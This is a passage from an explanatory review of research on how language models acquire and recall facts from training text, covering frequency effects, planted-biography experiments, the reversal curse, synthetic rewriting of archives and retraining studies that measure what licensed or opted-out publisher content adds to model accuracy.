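where α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for these coefficients to work, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. With 100,000 works, the quality would be 0.46. For a model with one billion parameters, the same tenfold increase would raise quality only from 0.03 to 0.05, because that model is on the flat lower end of the curve.

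In the middle of the range, straight lines are a good enough approximation. Smith and colleagues report that quality rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in parameters within a family such as Meta's Llama models, and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in works. A model that scores 0.40 on a topic with 1,000 works should score about 0.48 on a topic with 10,000. A model from the same family with ten times the parameters should score about 0.62 on the original topic. Getting that improvement from frequency alone would take about 560 times as many works (0.22 ÷ 0.08 = 2.75 tenfold increases).

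Model size and the number of works together explain about 60% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.599). Size accounts for 42 percentage points, and the number of works adds 18. Much of the rest must come from differences in training, because models of the same size differed in quality by as much as 0.23.

Larger models also made different kinds of errors. The service could verify only 22 of the 215 references produced by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Larger models often named a real paper but got some details wrong. They also correctly cited more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

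DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall score. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range of the data. Climate change and rural school dropout are also the two extremes of the list. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between this model's quality and the number of works was only 0.02, because the model got most references right. For the strongest models, frequency may matter mainly for very obscure subjects.

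S counts works on a topic, so the slope of 0.08 does not measure the effect of repeating a single fact. A model that can choose any ten references on climate change will also probably choose famous ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only scholarly references. One of them co-founded the checking service, although in a comparison with human reviewers the service never certified a fabricated reference as real.

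### Frequency and other causes

Well-known facts appear more often in training text, but they also tend to appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, either of which might help a model learn them. Newer models are often both larger and trained on better text, so researchers comparing models attribute some of the effect of better text to size. Kandpal and colleagues strengthened the case for a causal link between frequency and accuracy by deleting relevant documents and retraining, which lowered accuracy.

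A wrong answer about a rare fact also does not show whether the model failed to encode the fact or failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that strong models had often encoded such facts but could not recall them. And counting mentions treats all documents alike, so a forum post that states AFP's profit counts as much as AFP's own article. A buyer therefore cannot tell from these studies whether a mention in a licensed source improves accuracy more than a mention elsewhere.

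### What a licensed copy adds

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of relevant documents grew from 10 to 10,000, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, if ten documents already mentioned AFP and its profit, an eleventh would raise the chance of a correct answer by about 0.4 points, and doubling the total to 20 would raise it by 3 points. If the web already covers a fact, one more authoritative copy does little to help a model recall it.

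Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents, because most of those zero counts were probably errors. The slope therefore doesn't show how much the first copy of a fact improves accuracy. A licence for unique material should matter most in supplying that first copy.

An archive can also make a large difference to accuracy if it repeats things that the web seldom mentions, as hospital notes do. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in a collection of American discharge notes. Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, the public text behind OLMo, showed what it means. Every openly available general-purpose model they tested got it wrong. MeLLaMA 13B, which was trained further on hospital notes and other medical text, explained 84% of a set of such abbreviations, compared with 61% for the model it started from. The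 abbreviations came from the same hospital's notes, which favoured MeLLaMA, but the result still shows that thousands of extra mentions can improve accuracy.

General collections of text are less likely to fill these gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five, including Wikipedia and several large web samples, and found that they mostly agreed on which facts were common and which were rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

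Deduplication then removes some of the repetition that a developer has paid for. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it as standard practice. It is especially relevant to news, because many papers print the same agency story. *Merlin* (2026) cites a measurement that exact duplicates made up 18.6% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, compared with 6.7% of the web collection C4. If 40 newspapers carry AFP's report unchanged, a deduplicated training set may contain it only once. Articles that report the same figure in different words are more likely to be kept.

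*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives the usual reason for removing duplicates, that "repeated documents add no new knowledge" and waste computation. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises earlier findings that careful deduplication reduces word-for-word memorisation and often improves a model overall. But repeated documents can still help a model retain the facts in them. Developers can make up for the lost copies by repeating trusted sources, though too much repetition can make a model worse.

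### When the common statement is the wrong one

Even true sentences can lead a model to a false answer. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but English text mentions him more often with Chicago. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, examined whether BERT and similar older models, which fill in a missing word, simply choose the answer that appears most often with the subject. They estimated that appearing most often with the subject made an answer about 18.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen by one version of BERT, in a test that included many prompts for which that answer was wrong. The estimate relies on statistical adjustment rather than retraining, so an unmeasured factor could have distorted it.

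*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a common statement leads a model to ignore the detail that distinguishes a rarer one. For example, a model asked for AFP's 2023 profit might give a widely reported figure from another year.

Other errors come from text that is false. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. The best model of the time answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models had little of the post-training that chatbots now get, but Jia and colleagues found that more recent models also repeated some disputed medical claims, particularly when the question took the claim for granted. Four general models supported a claim in 10% of their answers when asked whether there was any evidence for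 it, and in 31% when asked how the supposed effect worked.

The share of documents on each side seemed to matter more than the number. Jia and colleagues estimated that 46,000 documents in Dolma support a link between vaccines and autism, but these are only 31% of the documents that take a position. Only about 330 documents support magnet therapy for arthritis, but they make up 66% of those that take a position on it. None of the three models with public training text denied the claim about magnets. The study covered only 12 claims, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, accurate text could help even when a false claim is widespread, if it contradicts the claim often enough. But news publishers were also among the main sources of the disputed claims, along with blogs and commercial health sites.

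Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When there was one of each and the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters slightly favoured the correct solution. Of the total probability it gave to the correct answer and all the possible errors, 59% went to the correct answer, whereas copying the frequencies would give 50%. When the two kinds of solution were equally common but the incorrect ones all followed the same false rule, the model showed no preference. When the false rule was more common, the model usually preferred the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

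On this evidence, scattered misprints are less dangerous than an error that everyone repeats in the same form. Even the small advantage that correct answers have over random errors in mathematics may not extend to arbitrary facts such as AFP's profit.

Real documents also carry signs of their reliability, which Krestnikov deliberately kept equal. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal, correctly spelled text and tend to repeat its claims. This preference should favour professional publishers, but it seems to depend on whether text with these features usually agrees with most of the data. Li and colleagues could remove the preference, or create new ones, by changing that agreement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied conflicting statements in the prompt instead of the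 training text. They found that 13 models preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating information from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

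## Experiments that plant known facts in training text

When researchers plant invented people or events in training text, they know every time the model saw each fact. If they choose each person's details at random, the model cannot guess them. Every planted statement is correct by definition, so a wrong answer cannot come from an error in the text.

Wrong answers are still common. In one experiment, a model that could complete 100,000 biographies almost perfectly answered fewer than 10% of questions about the people in them. In another, a model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and learned almost nothing from them, because the biographies made up too little of its training text.

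### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They wrote one six-sentence biography for each person, always giving the details in that order, and trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 540 passes over the whole set. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further, on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies had appeared in its training text just as often.

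When given a biography up to the start of a detail, the model predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. It had encoded the facts, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, getting a third right, probably because the date came straight after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training text included five biographies of each person, each with different wording and sentence order. It was 41% when only the wording varied and 70% when only the order varied. This suggests that a model would learn more from 40 newspapers that each rewrite AFP's report than from 40 that print it unchanged.

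To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each person's details from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. With the fixed biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned that somebody with this birth date, home town and degree works at Meta, so a question that contained only the person's name did not supply enough of those details. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six details almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

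However, a model can sometimes learn to use a fact that appears in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this group alone. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although those people still had only one biography each. With more natural biographies written by Meta's Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help. A model may therefore learn to use a single report on a small company's profit if the rest of its training text describes other companies' profits in many ways.

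Including questions and answers in pretraining also helped. When the model was trained on everyone's biographies together with questions and answers about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one fixed biography per person. But four of every five training entries were questions, a far higher share than a developer would use.

### Facts learned in one direction

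Rewording a fact helps less if every version puts the name and description in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. Given the description, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time if the paraphrases had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the latter case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Given the name, it supplied the description 50.0% of the time if the name had come first in training and 0.1% of the time if the name had come last.

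Training the model on other facts in both orders did not help, nor did using more examples. A model can reverse a sentence in its input, so the difficulty is with facts it learned in training. However, tests of finished models suggest that in some of these cases the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. They call this evidence tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed training on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. With the same amount of computing, models trained this way did far better on reversed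 questions than models trained the ordinary way.

### Gains and losses during training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured how each exposure to a passage affected a model. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved versions and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either verbatim or paraphrased.

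Each appearance made the planted facts more probable at once, and then part of the gain faded as the model trained on other text. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after its peak

R falls by about a × log(t₂/t₁)

so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the earliest version of the model that Chang's team tested, the constant a was 0.26 for the exact sentences in repeated passages and 0.20 for those in paraphrased ones. But repeated passages also gave larger gains to begin with, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached about the same level. In the latest version, the advantage of paraphrases in slowing forgetting was small or absent.

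This supports rewording much less strongly than the biographies did. Chang's team measured the probability OLMo assigned to the right words within a sentence, which is an easier test than answering a question. OLMo had also trained on at least 170 billion tokens of varied text beforehand, which may have helped it as the second group of biographies helped the first.

If a fact appears so rarely that the model loses everything it gained from one appearance before the next, the model can never build up knowledge of it, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues propose that this explains why models fail on long-tail facts. They estimated the longest gap between appearances that still allows learning by extending the forgetting curves, so their explanation is more a hypothesis than an observation. A model with seven billion parameters learned more from each exposure than one with a billion,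 but further pretraining did not increase the amount a model learned per exposure.

The timing of an exposure may also matter. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies that were reworded each time they appeared. The model soon learned which universities and cities were common, but went through a long plateau before it began to connect people with their details. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the model was developing its attention patterns, which determine how information passes between words, in this case from a person's name to the place where a detail belongs. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

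Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau. Starting training with a subset of the people shortened the plateau and left the model with more knowledge at the end. If large models behave the same way, a developer would do well not to use up a licensed archive at the very start of training.

### How much a model can hold

A model's size limits how many facts it can store. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so identifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All the details of one invented person come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

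Models of many shapes and sizes stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100 exposures. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the models' capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits with the same software more than halved it. A model could therefore lose facts when a developer compresses it to make it cheaper to run.

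How well a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li made "useful" biographies one eighth of the text and "junk" the other seven eighths, with 100 exposures to each useful fact. The capacity devoted to useful facts was one twentieth of what it had been with 100 exposures and no junk. More repetition recovered most of the loss, bringing capacity to a third of that no-junk level with 300 exposures and about three quarters with 1,000.

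The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared during training. These biographies were neither false nor badly written. When the researchers replaced them with biographies of 1,000 people that were repeated many times, the junk no longer reduced how much the model learned of the useful facts. The damage therefore came from facts that were never repeated. Even a carefully checked archive of obituaries and council votes contains many such facts.

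Marking the source restored much of the capacity. When every useful biography began with a special token, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, and at 300 exposures it vanished. The model learned without instruction to prioritize storing text that carried the token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a web domain such as wikipedia.org at the top of each document could have the same effect. A developer who has licensed a publisher's archive could easily do this. But the marked facts in the experiment recurred 100 times or more, and a marker may help less with a source whose facts appear only once.

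### When a small collection leaves almost no trace

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found that accuracy on the biographies could rise sharply as their share of the text increased. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had almost zero accuracy when the biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. A 70-million-parameter model with fewer biographies learned almost none of them at shares up to 25%. Its accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers trained it 16 times longer at a 20% share, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times.

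They explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model minimizes its total loss by using its capacity where each extra bit reduces loss the most. If the biographies are rare enough, that is always in the web text. Because all the biographies are equally common, they become worth storing at nearly the same point. Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, and their many separate thresholds could average out to the gradual rise in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found.

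The theory predicts how the minimum frequency, f, depends on the number of parameters, M:

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. With biographies of unequal frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with a prediction of 1.28. In three families of finished models, including Llama 2, the popularity that a real subject needed before the model reliably answered questions about it also fell as the models grew.

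At an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. This can mislead buyers, because developers often test a dataset on a small model to save money, and an archive that appears worthless in that test may still be useful to a model 100 times larger.

### A licensed archive in a web-scale mixture

Suppose a developer licenses one million articles of 500 tokens each, and each article contains one fact that appears nowhere else. The archive has 500 million tokens, so a single pass through it makes up 0.01% of a training run of five trillion tokens. That share is small but plausible, since Gu's team points out that Wikipedia provides less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2.

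A model with ten billion parameters could store 20 billion bits, far more than the 20 million the archive needs if each fact takes 20 bits. But each fact gets only one exposure. Suppose that a model with one billion parameters would need 1,000 exposures to learn a fact in a run of this length. If the exponent of 1.15 held at larger sizes, a model with ten billion parameters would need about 70 exposures, and one with 100 billion about five. The starting figure of 1,000 is invented and the exponent comes from small models, so these numbers only illustrate how the required exposures fall as models grow.

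For the ten-billion-parameter model, the developer could repeat the archive 70 times. That would take 35 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run, and every repetition would have the same wording. Stating each fact in 70 short notes of 25 tokens would take only 1.75 billion tokens, and the notes could vary the wording and the order. If there were room for just 35 passes, it would make sense to discard half of the articles and repeat the rest 70 times, because the model would then learn half of the facts instead of none.

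Gu and colleagues further trained a 410-million-parameter model on text that was 10% real Wikipedia biographies, covering 275,000 people. Randomly discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding compressed notes with each person's name, birth date and occupation had the same effect when the notes were 10% as long as the original biographies. When they were 30% as long, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The notes covered only a few details, so adding them would not work as well for an investigation or an analysis.

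### Adding facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning looks like a cheaper way to add an archive to a finished model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning on new facts, using real facts and Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

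The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it less accurate on facts it already knew. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 25.8% if training continued until it had learned them all. Its accuracy on facts it had known reliably was 95.6% at the early stop and 55.8% at the end. With a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, overall accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

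Zucchet and colleagues found the same effect using biographies of invented people. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new biographies, their model lost much of what it had learned from the old ones and learned little from the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. One possible explanation is that training on new answers makes their words more probable even in unrelated contexts, an effect that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes from earlier work.

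### Rewriting a small archive many times

Further training works better if the developer first turns the archive into a much larger and more varied body of text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the important people, places and ideas in each document and then write about how they are related in that document, taking two or three at a time. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original.

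The team continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new text, then asked it multiple-choice questions without showing it the sources. Its accuracy improved 80% as much as it would have with the sources available. Plain rephrasing soon stopped helping because the paraphrases were too similar. The extra training also improved answers when the system could retrieve the documents, so developers can use both.

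In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose ways to study each document, such as a timeline, an analogy or self-test questions, and then write them. To compare this with simpler methods, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words of text from each method. They tested the trained models on SimpleWikiQA, a set of obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings.

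| Text made from the source documents | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Documents repeated unchanged | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No extra training, but source supplied with the question | 65.9% | 44.4% |

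Active Reading did about as well on the Wikipedia questions as giving the original model the source. On the financial questions, many of which require reasoning about the figures, giving the original model the document still worked much better. A larger model given the source answered 91% of the Wikipedia questions, so Active Reading's 66% is well short of what the documents would support.

Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions also fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added four or sixteen times as many other documents. They recovered most of the loss by making larger changes to the weights at each step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. They then turned six million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

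This rewriting takes a lot of computing, and the model that does it can introduce errors into text that was accurate when the publisher delivered it. EntiGraph reduces this risk by keeping the source document in the prompt. It is still in use, for instance in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). SynPro, a newer method described in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), trains the rewriting model itself, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for producing text about what the main model has yet to learn. Whenever the main model stops improving, the developers update the rewriter and generate a new batch. A buyer who plans to use any of these methods should check that the licence allows it.

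### Do results from invented text carry over?

Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts because a model might treat them differently from real ones. That worry is reasonable. A real company's profit is connected to its size, its industry and last year's result, and these connections may help a model learn the figure or lead it to a plausible wrong one. Invented biographies have no such connections, and they never contradict one another or go out of date.

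Most of the models in these experiments are small, and many were trained on little or nothing besides biographies, which probably makes the worst results too pessimistic. The 9.7% accuracy on fixed biographies comes from a model trained on only one description of each person, whereas any model trained on the web has been given several descriptions of some people. A threshold of 30% or 40% of the training text would rule out learning from almost any archive, but large models do learn from Wikipedia when it makes up less than 0.1% of their training text. Gu's team expects sudden jumps to be less visible in a varied collection, even if each fact has its own threshold.

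The benefit of restating facts has the best support outside the artificial setting, since it appeared with real Wikipedia articles and financial filings and with models of eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts also caused damage when the facts were real. The evidence for marking sources is more limited because it comes from invented biographies, in which the marker perfectly separated useful text from junk. In a news archive, the publisher's name applies equally to facts that many other sources repeat and facts that nobody else reports.

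## Retraining with and without publishers' content

To find out what publishers' text adds to a model, researchers can train the same model with and without the text and compare the answers. Teams in Norway and Switzerland have done this with books, newspapers and websites. In both cases, scores on general knowledge changed by no more than about two points. But when other researchers removed every mention of particular people and places from the training text, models learned much less about them. Removing publishers' text has less effect because most facts in a newspaper also appear somewhere else.

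### Norway's books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers told their government they wanted compensation if developers trained language models on their works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library of Norway for evidence to base a payment scheme on. The library set up a project called Mímir with two universities and reported the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024).

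The team built two text corpora. The base corpus had 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, government reports, and books and newspapers that the team could use freely. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including everything in the base corpus plus 18 billion words of books and 9 billion words of newspapers that publishers control, some of it from behind paywalls. The team trained a model with seven billion parameters on each corpus for the same number of steps, or about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one.

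The team trained two more models from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, rather than from scratch. They made another nine by further training the base model, each on one part of the publishers' text, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four were versions of the main models with extra training in following instructions. The team tested all 17 models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills scored from 0 to 100.

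### Better Norwegian, but few extra facts

The extended corpus raised the total score across the nine skills from 414 to 442, a gain of 6.7%. Command of Norwegian, summarising, and judging whether a review is favourable account for about nine tenths of that gain. World knowledge, which the team tested with questions on subjects such as history, geography and science, rose only from 41.1 to 43.4.

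Like the English TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test covers common misconceptions. De la Rosa and colleagues merged it with a test of social bias, and the combined score fell from 53.5 to 51.0. The drop could mean that the model became less truthful, more biased or both.

| Training text | World knowledge | Fairness and truthfulness | Norwegian language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | 41.1 | 53.5 | 38.3 |
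| Extended corpus | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| Base, then newspapers | 41.6 | 48.0 | 58.2 |
| Base, then nonfiction books | 41.1 | 56.5 | 52.5 |
| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | 41.9 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Base, then fiction books | 39.7 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 58.9 | 64.9 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B, then base corpus | 53.3 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B, then extended corpus | 51.5 | 54.6 | 48.5 |

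Even the small gain in world knowledge may not come from the publishers. To keep the same balance of languages in both collections, the team added more text in other languages along with the Norwegian books and newspapers. Publishers supplied only about 27 billion of the extra 42 billion words. Wikipedia text nearly tripled, from 1.0 to 2.8 billion words, which could easily help a model answer quiz questions.

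The nine models with further training avoid this problem because all of their extra text came from publishers. Newspapers raised the overall score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. World knowledge scores barely changed. Nonfiction books and newspapers together gave the best result, less than one point above the base model, and fiction lowered the score by 1.4 points. Fiction made the model's writing more varied. Nonfiction books raised the combined fairness and truthfulness score by three points and newspapers lowered it by more than five, which is hard to explain without separate figures for fairness and truthfulness. The team did not train a comparison model for the same number of extra steps on the base corpus, so some of these changes may reflect longer training.

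The results for the models that started from Mistral 7B are the least encouraging for anyone hoping to improve factual accuracy by buying data. Before this Norwegian training, Mistral 7B scored 58.9 on world knowledge, higher than all 17 of the project's models, even though the questions were in Norwegian. Further training on the base corpus lowered its score to 53.3, and training on the extended corpus lowered it to 51.5. The further training probably erased some of what the model had learned, and the publishers' text did not make up for the loss. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of training may matter more than the quality or legal status of the text. They also point out that Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material.

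Training the two from-scratch models to follow instructions roughly halved the overall gap between them, although the extended model stayed about three points ahead on world knowledge. Once the results were known, some rights holders asked to reinterpret their agreements, and the team removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base corpus before releasing models to the public. The released models performed about as well as the originals.

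### When websites opt out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured what a developer loses by leaving out websites whose owners do not want AI companies to copy them. Owners can state this in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Many of the sites that block AI crawlers belong to major publishers, including the New York Times, so a developer would often otherwise seek a licence for this text.

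The team started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and another on the filtered one, using 100 billion tokens for each. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

On ten general benchmarks, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well took out another 4% of the tokens, and a third model trained on what remained averaged 42.6. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25, the three models scored 32.0, 32.0 and 31.8.

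The filtered model's slight lead depends on one test, in which the model must identify what a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5 on that test, compared with 52.2 for the unfiltered model and 50 for guessing. Without the test, the unfiltered model would lead by about 0.3 points. Neither lead is large enough to mean much.

### Copies on other sites

The gap is small partly because blocking a publisher's site does not remove copies of its articles from the rest of the web. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared at least 50 consecutive words with a New York Times article. These made up 0.354% of the unfiltered collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. One site had quoted an opinion piece at length, and another had republished an article about a computing laboratory set up by Google and a NASA partner. For the science news site Medical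 Xpress, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%, because much of what it publishes comes from universities and news agencies that also distribute it elsewhere.

This search finds only copied wording. If a blogger reports AFP's profit in their own words, the fact stays in the filtered collection even after every copy of AFP's sentence has been removed. The experiment therefore measures the value of the publishers' own pages when much of their content is available elsewhere, not what would happen if their reporting did not exist.

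### Where leaving sites out did make a difference

Fan and colleagues found larger gaps on parts of Pinocchio, a benchmark that divides factual questions by type. The filtered model did worse on facts that usually appear in tables, lists or databases, and on false statements written to mislead a model. The team suggest that tables are common in the scientific and medical pages the filter removed, and that newspaper articles may help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation. Removing all the news publishers caused no drop on facts that change over time or on political claims, where one would expect journalism to help most.

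To test the effect on particular subjects, the team took models trained on filtered text and added some of the blocked sites back during the final stage of training. Nine medical sites, including WebMD and the JAMA Network, made the clearest difference. In models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding these sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on claims about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or mathematics sites instead changed these two scores by at most 1.1 points.

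The medical gain was much less clear after 100 billion tokens, when one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.4. The ten news sites that the team put back may also have had less effect partly because they supplied about one billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites.

### Questions about the removed articles

General benchmarks contain few questions that a reader would need the New York Times to answer. Fan and colleagues therefore had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions based on Times articles in the unfiltered collection. Guessing would give a score of 25%. The unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly, the filtered model 27.5%, and the model trained without any news publishers 27.3%.

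The team conclude that leaving out the articles deprived the model of specific knowledge. That is plausible, but the difference is 14 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points. Adding the blocked news sites back at the end of training raised the score from 27.5% to 28.0% in the shorter run and left it almost unchanged in the longer one, at 30.1% compared with 30.2%. Training on 17 times as much filtered text, which contained none of the Times's own pages, helped more than the articles did.

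In another test, the models had to choose between the real continuation of an article and three versions with a factual error. The unfiltered model scored 50.6% and the filtered one 48.6%. The test is closer to one of encoding than of recall, because the model sees the article's own wording. The unfiltered model also reproduced slightly longer passages word for word.

Much larger models scored well even without the articles. DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% of its own questions correctly without them and 99.0% with them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% without them. These models may have learned the facts from the Times or other coverage, or inferred the answers from clues in the questions. Either way, a model that scores only a few points above guessing is a poor test of how much the articles help a large model. The smaller model may not even have been trained on many of the articles, since 100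 billion tokens is a small part of a collection of trillions.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

The two Comma models, trained on the Common Pile, show how much a model can learn without any text that needs a paid licence. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with other seven-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens. After one trillion tokens, Comma scored 42.4 on MMLU, compared with 34.8 for Meta's first Llama model, 40.3 for OpenLLaMA and 45.2 for StableLM. After two trillion, it scored 49.8, ahead of Llama 2 at 45.8 and DeepSeek LLM at 48.5. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, both Comma models came last in their groups.

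News made up only 0.04% of Comma's training text, even though the team repeated the news articles six times. Research papers from a single collection made up 27%. A model can evidently do well on MMLU with almost no journalism, which is unsurprising because the exam mostly covers academic subjects. But such a model may know very little about last year's company results or a local election.

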